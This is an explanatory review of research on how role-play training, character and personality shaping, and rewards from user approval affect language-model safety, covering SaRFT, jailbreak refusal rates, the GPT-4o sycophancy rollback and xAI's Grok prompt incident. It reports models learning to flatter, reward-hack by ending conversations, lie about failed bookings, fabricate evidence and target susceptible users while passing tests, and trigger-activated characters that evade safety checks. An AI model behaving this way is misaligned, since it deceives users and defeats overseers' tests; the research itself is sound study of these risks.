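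| Cipher (encoded requests) | 75% → 48.8% | 0% → 20.0% | 25% → 77.5% |
| CodeChameleon (encrypted requests inside coding tasks) | 29% → 42.0% | 1% → 7.0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| GCG (automatically generated strings of text) | 90% → 56.6% | 88% → 75.8% | 90% → 71.8% |
| Average | 78.8% → 46.1% | 45.6% → 47.3% | 30.4% → 35.9% |

On average, Llama became much easier to jailbreak, while Qwen and Gemma became slightly harder. The averages for Qwen and Gemma combine large changes in both directions, and the GCG attack worked better on all three models after training. Most of Gemma's improvement came from encoded requests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training damaged the models' ability to decode such requests, which would mean they became less capable rather than more careful. But that can't be the full explanation, because a model that misreads a request has no particular reason to refuse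 it.

LoRA didn't reliably preserve refusals either. On average across three sets of plain harmful requests, Llama refused more often with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (83.3% compared with 73.0%), and Qwen refused slightly more often (83.0% compared with 81.3%). Gemma refused less often with LoRA (85.7% compared with 91.4%).

### Penalising change on the riskiest examples

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning). It looks for the training examples most likely to weaken safety for a particular character and limits how much the model can change on those examples.

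The method starts with two system prompts for the original model. One describes the character. The other gives the same description and then tells the model to ignore moral and legal limits. For each training question x with in-character answer y, the researchers compute two scores:

s_role = log [ π_role(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

s_unsafe = log [ π_unsafe(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π₀ is the probability of the answer under the original model with no system prompt, and π_role and π_unsafe are its probabilities under the two prompts. A high s_role means the answer suits the character, and a high s_unsafe means it suits the character with the limits removed. SaRFT marks an example as harmful if s_unsafe is greater than s_role. Because both scores subtract log π₀(y|x), this is the same as checking whether π_unsafe is greater than π_role.

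Suppose a model is learning to be Gaston, and two of the training answers have these invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | Original | Role prompt | Unsafe prompt | s_role | s_unsafe | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the user for asking | −60 | −40 | −35 | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Answers properly, then boasts | −50 | −30 | −38 | 20 | 12 | No |

Both answers suit Gaston equally well. The mocking one is more likely still when the prompt removes his limits, so SaRFT marks it.

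The model then trains on all the examples, including the marked ones, with the loss

L = L_CE + λ · L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss from supervised fine-tuning, the sum of −log π(y|x) over every example. (The paper's formula contains an extra factor of π, which looks like a misprint.) L_KL is a KL penalty that applies only to the marked examples:

L_KL = Σ π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it separately for each character and model.

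To see the effect, take one word of the mocking answer and suppose the original model gives it a probability of 30%. Ordinary training pushes that probability, q, towards 100%. If λ is 1, training instead minimises

−ln q + q ln(q/0.3) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.7)

which is lowest when q is about 66%. The model still picks up some of Gaston's rudeness, but stays closer to the original.

SaRFT marked 41.3% of Gaston's examples, 40.4% of Freddy Krueger's, 27.2% of Queen Catherine's and 19.7% of Hawking's. This order only roughly matches how unsafe the characters were, since Freddy refused far less than Gaston. The researchers read the examples and found Gaston's marked answers more abrasive and exaggerated than his unmarked ones. Hawking's marked answers sounded less like him, so in his case staying in character and staying safe seemed to go together.

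The researchers compared SaRFT with four existing methods. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the training data. Vaccine adds small disturbances during alignment training so that the model's internal representations resist later changes. SPPFT freezes the layers that matter most for safety. SEAL trains a ranking system that favours safe, high-quality examples. Each cell below gives the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, then on jailbreaks, after training all the weights:

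| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.1%, 78.8% | 94.3%, 45.6% | 98.1%, 30.4% |
| Ordinary role-play training | 73.0%, 46.1% | 81.3%, 47.3% | 91.4%, 35.9% |
| SafeInstr | 76.7%, 50.5% | 82.7%, 47.6% | 87.8%, 24.6% |
| Vaccine | 74.5%, 34.7% | 72.4%, 50.8% | 71.6%, 29.0% |
| SPPFT | 78.1%, 49.5% | 82.3%, 50.1% | 90.3%, 27.0% |
| SEAL | 73.8%, 31.8% | 81.5%, 40.5% | 91.0%, 26.3% |
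| SaRFT | 87.1%, 62.5% | 92.0%, 54.5% | 95.2%, 39.5% |

Without LoRA, SaRFT had the highest refusal rates after training in every comparison, and its role-play scores were within 0.3 points of ordinary training. Llama's refusal rate still fell 8 points on plain requests and 16 on jailbreaks. With LoRA, SEAL had slightly higher refusal rates than SaRFT on plain requests in Llama and Gemma, but its models were less convincing in their roles and refused fewer jailbreaks.

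SaRFT's selection of examples accounts for only part of its benefit. When the researchers applied the same KL penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 82.9% of plain harmful requests, about 10 points more than with ordinary training, compared with SaRFT's improvement of 14 points. Applying the penalty only to examples that SaRFT had *not* marked gave almost the same result as random selection, 82.3%. Selection mattered more for jailbreaks, where SaRFT gave 62.5% and random examples gave 46.4%, no real improvement on ordinary training. A developer who wants a simple safeguard against plain harmful requests could therefore get most of SaRFT's benefit by applying a KL penalty to any of the data.

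ROSE leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts the probability of each word as the model writes. It restored Llama's refusal rate on plain requests to 94.5%, but removed more than half of the improvement in role-playing. None of the models in these comparisons had more than 9 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how well SaRFT would work on larger ones.

### Villains, voices and narrow training

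The difference between the Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine models suggests that villainous content causes much of the loss of safety. But villainous content doesn't explain why the model trained to play Hawking also refused less often. Learning to speak in character might weaken refusals whoever the character is, or any narrow training might do it. Zhao and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because they didn't train a copy of the model on the same questions with ordinary answers.

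Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 answer one set of everyday questions in three characters: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one and one that confidently made things up. The questions, about health, careers and car maintenance, came from earlier research on emergent misalignment. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, and other copies on wrong advice with no particular character.

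The evil answers caused much broader misalignment than the wrong advice did. Models trained on wrong advice scored close to zero for malicious intent, even though OpenAI had found that such advice could make a model misbehave widely. The results may differ because Su and colleagues counted only replies that showed clear intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts, so careless and false answers didn't qualify. The wrong advice also lowered MMLU scores, but the evil answers hardly changed them, so the evil models' behaviour wasn't a side effect of a general loss of ability.

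The researchers then wrote harmful requests in a framing that suited each character. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave instructions someone could use. These are the attack success rates before and after character training:

| Character | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% → 76% | 0% → 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% → 56% | 0% → 45% |
| Confidently false | 0% → 72% | 0% → 81% |

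The sycophantic model is the most relevant to ordinary developers. It was trained on flattering answers to people asking about their health or their cars, with no instruction to be malicious, yet it became far easier to attack. However, the researchers compared these models only with the original models, without this training. A model trained to have a kind character might also have become more vulnerable to requests written in that character's style, much as Xiao and colleagues found for poems and news stories.

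A character can also go undetected in testing. In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained models on 500 in-character answers and 500 ordinary ones, with a trigger, such as a rare word, before the questions that got in-character answers. Without the trigger, the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests. Attacks that combined the trigger with a framing that suited the character succeeded 44% to 95% of the time. A product that uses a cue to switch on a character therefore needs testing with that cue present.

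Villainous or dishonest answers are clearly enough to cause harm, then, but they aren't necessary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, used LoRA to train three models on GPT-4's answers to questions about Singapore. Thousands of the answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". The researchers rewrote the answers as plain paragraphs and made four versions of the data, with or without those identity statements and with or without an instruction to be a tourist guide. They tested the models on 5,000 plain harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreaks. Each cell gives the attack success rate for the plain requests, then for the jailbreaks:

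| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.4%, 36.7% | 16.0%, 93.8% | 4.1%, 86.5% |
| Identity statements | 3.1%, 33.5% | 24.0%, 91.6% | 4.3%, 75.0% |
| Identity statements and tourist guide | 4.5%, 37.4% | 26.0%, 87.9% | 4.3%, 68.6% |
| Neither | 39.3%, 90.4% | 38.0%, 94.0% | 5.8%, 83.2% |
| Tourist guide only | 64.2%, 96.4% | 32.8%, 94.7% | 6.4%, 89.7% |

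Removing the identity statements caused most of Llama's loss of safety. Adding the tourist guide role weakened its safety much further, but only when those statements were absent. With the statements present, the role made Mistral and Qwen2 somewhat harder to jailbreak.

The same team tested the effect of the role separately, using medical data that included an instruction to be a medical professional. Removing this instruction lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama from 95.8% to 77.3%, but made little difference for Mistral or Qwen2.

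Li, Chen and colleagues think "as an AI" statements protect a model because they reinforce the identity it learned during alignment. Or the statements may simply give the model practice in declining, since many are mild refusals, such as telling the user that the model can't provide real-time information. Role-play data usually lacks such statements. For example, the character prompt that Zhao and colleagues took from RoleBench includes an instruction never to reveal that the model is an AI.

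The format of the medical answers also mattered. Rewriting them as structured lists lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama from 95.8% to 70.3%. In an earlier study of Llama 2, He and colleagues found the opposite, with harmful replies becoming far more common when ordinary answers were turned into lists. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that models prefer different formats, probably because of their earlier training, so neither result gives developers a rule for every model.

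Narrow training alone can't explain these results, because Llama's refusals held up well on the Singapore data as long as the identity statements stayed in. The content of the answers probably explains most of the gap between heroes and villains, and the loss of the AI identity may explain why harmless characters also refuse less. The effect of voice is still unclear. To isolate it, researchers would need to rewrite answers in a character's voice without changing their substance, identity statements or refusals.

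### Traits that leave safety alone or improve it

Other researchers have changed one personality trait at a time, usually without training. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered the activations of Qwen2.5-7B towards each end of the Big Five traits and tested it on AdvBench. The original model's attack success rate was 25.3%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell:

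| Trait | Towards the high end | Towards the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive: +4.5 | Consistent: −4.8 |
| Conscientiousness | Dependable: −0.4 | Careless: +3.8 |
| Extraversion | Outgoing: +1.2 | Solitary: −1.3 |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate: −1.2 | Self-interested: +0.6 |
| Neuroticism | Nervous: −4.2 | Calm: −0.3 |

Six of the ten changes were reductions, and most were too small to mean much. Some changes were small because the steering barely affected the trait itself. The model was already very dependable and calm, so steering it further in those directions had little effect. Steering it toward self-interest raised its score for that trait only from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, whereas steering it toward carelessness raised that score from 2.8 to 83.8.

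These results are much milder than those in *Persona Non Grata*, where steering Llama towards a careful, kind persona made most attacks succeed. The baseline is also puzzling, because Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 99% of AdvBench prompts. The two teams must have tested or scored the model differently, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the totals.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested several larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, using system prompts made of adjectives from personality research, such as "extremely careless". Low conscientiousness was the most damaging setting and lowered scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 percentage points. High extraversion made models less truthful, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8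 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3.

Other personality settings did no harm or helped a little. High conscientiousness improved scores on questions about moral duties by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama-3-70B, though Llama 4's score fell slightly. Asking GPT-4.1 to be average on all five traits raised its TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points.

The low-conscientiousness result may not show a loss of safety, because most of these tests are multiple-choice questions, not requests for harmful help. A model playing someone lazy and negligent may just pick wrong answers, and its MMLU scores also fell substantially. One of the tests, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help people build weapons, so a lower score on it isn't obviously a loss of safety. Combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism gives clearer evidence. This combination lowered GPT-4.1's score on everyday moral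 judgements by 26.4 points, but its MMLU score by less than 3 points.

A persona that cares about safety can make a model refuse more. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona through the prompt. Refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 53.2% to 70.9% with a long description and by half as much with a very short one. However, expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short description and to 66.3% with a long one. Personas could also only strengthen refusals that were already there. Two reasoning models that had lost their safety behaviour in earlier training refused nothing with any persona.

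Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, fine-tuned models to have a safe character. They used another model, Qwen3-Max, to create a kind, honest and polite persona. They then collected about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values, added a small number of jailbreak prompts, and had a language model answer them all in character. Finally, they expanded the answers into a wider range of scenarios and trained the models on the result.

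They chose personality questions because the answers say a lot about who is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer A to a question Q came from a role R is

P(R | Q, A) = P(A | Q, R) · P(R) / P(A | Q)

Suppose the safe character starts with a probability of 10%. If every character would give the same answer to a question about the capital of France, seeing that answer leaves the probability at 10%. If the safe character would give a certain answer to a moral question 80% of the time and other characters would give it 20% of the time, seeing that answer raises the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Training on such answers should therefore teach the character more efficiently than training on facts.

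Compared with ordinary training on refusals, this method made models more resistant to attacks that supply the first words of a harmful answer, and to kinds of jailbreak missing from the training data. The models also refused fewer harmless questions. If safety training usually affects only the opening words of a reply, training a character whose values shape the whole reply is a sensible alternative. The gains were clearest in pretrained models with no safety training, and Pang and colleagues claim success in only some of the settings where models were already aligned. Their data also included explicit refusals of jailbreaks, so the gains can't all be attributed to the character.

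### From research models to character products

Results from research models may not carry over to commercial character apps. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that commercial systems may have their own system prompts and methods of generating text, which also affect safety. Developers of these products also have different priorities.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, describes its role-play models for games in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026). Its GameMind Lab wrote profiles for 25 characters, 12 from a novel and 13 new ones set in the same world. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, and a smaller model played ten types of user, whose messages included typos, sudden changes of subject and attempts to attack the character. The lab fine-tuned its models on these conversations.

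With LoRA, the model learned the manner of speaking well but not the facts of the fictional world, so the lab trained all the weights. A character developer may therefore have a good reason to train all the weights, even though this reduced Llama's refusals more than LoRA did in experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

The lab then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = min(r_format, r_length, r_diversity)

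Each part of the reward is either 0 or 1. A reply earns the reward only if it follows the formatting rules, keeps its speech to 100 characters or fewer, and doesn't repeat earlier lines too closely. No part concerns safety. The simulated attacks in the earlier conversations may still have helped, since they gave the model examples of a character handling a hostile user.

Refusal tests such as AdvBench cover only some of the risks of a companion product. They don't measure how a character responds over weeks of conversation with a lonely teenager who never asks for anything forbidden. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about a 14-year-old boy who became obsessed with an AI character before he died by suicide, and note that no definitive evidence links the AI to his death.

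## Training on user approval and engagement

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose or wrote the replies that a model learned from. A developer can instead let users choose, by rewarding the model for replies that people like, react to or come back for. This can make a chatbot warmer without anyone writing warm examples. It can also teach the chatbot to flatter, because people sometimes like replies that are wrong or bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI suspects that a new reward based on users' ratings contributed, and experiments with simulated users show how such a reward could teach a model to flatter.

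### How approval can outweigh quality

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can reply in two ways. An honest reply, which explains why the plan will lose money, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. The developer combines the scores like this:

total reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

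The honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. The two are equal when w is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and above that the flattering reply scores higher.

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At w = 0.3, quality still has more than twice the weight of approval. The flattering reply scores higher anyway because the two replies differ by 0.5 in approval and only 0.2 in quality. A developer could therefore cross the threshold while believing that quality was the priority.

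How much this changes the model depends on how hard training pushes towards reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(k·r) / Z

where π₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number k measures the pressure, and a stronger KL penalty makes it smaller.

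Suppose the original model flatters the user 10% of the time and is otherwise honest. With w = 0.5, the flattering reply earns 0.15 more than the honest one, and training raises the flattery rate to 33% at k = 10 and 69% at k = 20. With w = 0.2, the flattering reply earns 0.06 less, and training at k = 20 lowers the rate to 3%. More training makes the model more sycophantic only if the flattering reply earns more than the honest one.

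To see how often real rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and had the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more accurate on the others.

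The bias comes from people's comparisons of replies, but a mild preference for agreement doesn't always produce it. Reward models usually learn from the log-odds of each preference, so strong preferences count for more. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of replies. In nine pairs, they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of about +0.41 each. In the tenth, where agreement would be dangerous, they choose it only 1% of the time, which gives −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correcting the user.

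That protection works only if raters recognise the danger. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

They also propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example with w = 0.5, a penalty of 0.15 would cancel the flattering reply's advantage and keep its probability at 10%. The method needs a reliable way to detect such agreement. The researchers derived it mathematically but did not train a model with it.

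### What users' reactions are worth

Developers have good reasons to use user feedback despite this risk. Paid raters follow guidelines the developer wrote, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Meta found that users' reactions also predict whether they keep using its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that reactions reflect more than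 a passing mood.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to retrain a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and tried three weights for hearts. Then they tested each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
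|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised hearts from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. Users liked the models' warmer tone, which was more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

Users also tended to give hearts when saying goodbye, and the model exploited this. With the highest weight, it sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered a user who typed gibberish with repeated farewells. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

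The effect on refusals was less visible. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct ones. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell by a similar amount in both retrained versions. In the paper's summary, Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The version with a weight of 0.1 is better evidence for the method, since it gained hearts with little loss elsewhere.

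Approval can also be misleading when a reply affects someone's life outside the chat. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In some, the model confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it scripted romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

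Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a machine. But some users later regretted sending messages that the model had drafted, and any thumbs-up they gave would have come before the regret.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that it had meant the update to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

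OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately before combining them.

The company then checked the combined model in four ways. It ran automated tests of abilities such as maths, coding and conversation. Internal experts chatted with the model in what the company called a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of ChatGPT users also tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions.

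The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

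The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

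OpenAI is sure of this sequence of events but less sure of the cause. Its second account gives an "early assessment" that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This would be like unintentionally raising w in the worked example. OpenAI also thinks the ratings probably made the shift larger, because users can favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

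OpenAI was more definite in its first account, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, spoke to more than 40 current and former employees and added details that don't always match. They report that staff called the new version HH. In the A/B test, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH praised users and prolonged conversations too much. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy.

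According to OpenAI, hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had been warned about the problem even though it had no test for it. The employees were also more certain about the cause, and said that internal teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. The company kept GG for its improvements in maths, science and coding.

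The same reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and the cases alone don't show that any version caused a crisis.

The pressure to please users continued after the rollback. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, agreed with users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Those complaints are evidence that some users want warmth, so a company that measures success by daily use may find it hard to keep a less agreeable model unchanged.

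### Engagement by instruction

A developer can also ask for engagement in a system prompt. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted extremist messages on the social network X. The cause was a prompt change rather than retraining. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours.

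xAI said it had found the lines responsible through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time. Willison (2025) reproduced the explanation. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to make replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed, including hate speech.

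Grok's behaviour resembles sycophancy, and Musk called the bot "too compliant to user prompts". But one of the three lines openly invited Grok to be offensive, and the explanation includes no figures from the ablations, so it isn't clear how much harm the request for engagement did by itself.

xAI could fix the problem by deleting text. The Decoder reports that the revised prompt told Grok not to engage directly with users who tried to manipulate or provoke it, though it still encouraged politically incorrect statements that had empirical support. A new prompt had only limited the damage from GPT-4o, because the unwanted behaviour was in its weights.

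### Harm aimed at susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model trained on user feedback can learn to give bad advice to the few users who reward it while behaving differently with everyone else. Developers therefore can't rely on feedback from sensible users to prevent this behavior.

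They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. An untrained copy of Llama-3-8B gave most of the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini gave the rest. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference training that learns from single replies marked good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. After each round, the new model talked to more simulated users, and their ratings became the next round's training data. The researchers tried this in four settings:

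| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

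The original model behaved well in nearly all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. For the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users sensible and kept a small group who would reward the model for encouraging a bad habit. A short background description suggested whether each user was independent or easily led. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could pick up on other cues.

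Ordinary tests are likely to miss this. The trained models scored about the same as the original on most standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. A company's A/B test could also show good results, since 98% of users would see a well-behaved model and the other 2% would be pleased with the responses they got.

The researchers tried two remedies. First they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased, but the models did better on the safety tests, so they looked safer than they were. Then the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from travelling, which is harder to notice.

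Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before replying. This reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer checking it for bad intentions would find mostly kind ones. However, such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The researchers simulated all the users and instructed them to reward bad behaviour. They call their setup for advice on risky choices unrealistic. The experiment doesn't measure how many real users would rate replies this way, though it shows that the number may not need to be large.

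### Competing for an audience

The decisions of customers, voters and jurors can serve as a reward in much the same way as a user's thumbs-up. Two research teams have trained models to win over such audiences. Neither was studying personality, but both measured what a model does when its reward depends on an audience's reaction rather than the truth.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned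 to predict what the simulated people had thought.

GPT-4o checked new messages for problems. These are the shares it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
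| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most by less than 2 percentage points. The increases look much larger in relative terms. Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts rose by 188.6%, a figure given in the paper's abstract, while Llama's fell by 28.9%. One post, by a model trained with text feedback, reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article had said at least 78.

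The abstract also pairs results from different models. It links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two versions of Llama trained with different methods. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% figure means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie, not that sales grew by 6.3%. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

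Some of the results depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of giving them life stories, misleading sales claims and populism still rose, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The researchers also measured the rise in harmful content only against the models before fine-tuning, not against a version trained on randomly chosen messages, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the audience's preferences rather than fine-tuning in general.

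Still, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which closely matches the result with simulated customers.

The second team found a much larger effect with a stronger form of training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the model had made something up. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

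After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction by an average of 0.86, up from 0.37 before training. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror, rose by more than 25%. The models also made more things up when asked to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained on.

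Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever was easier for the model to find.

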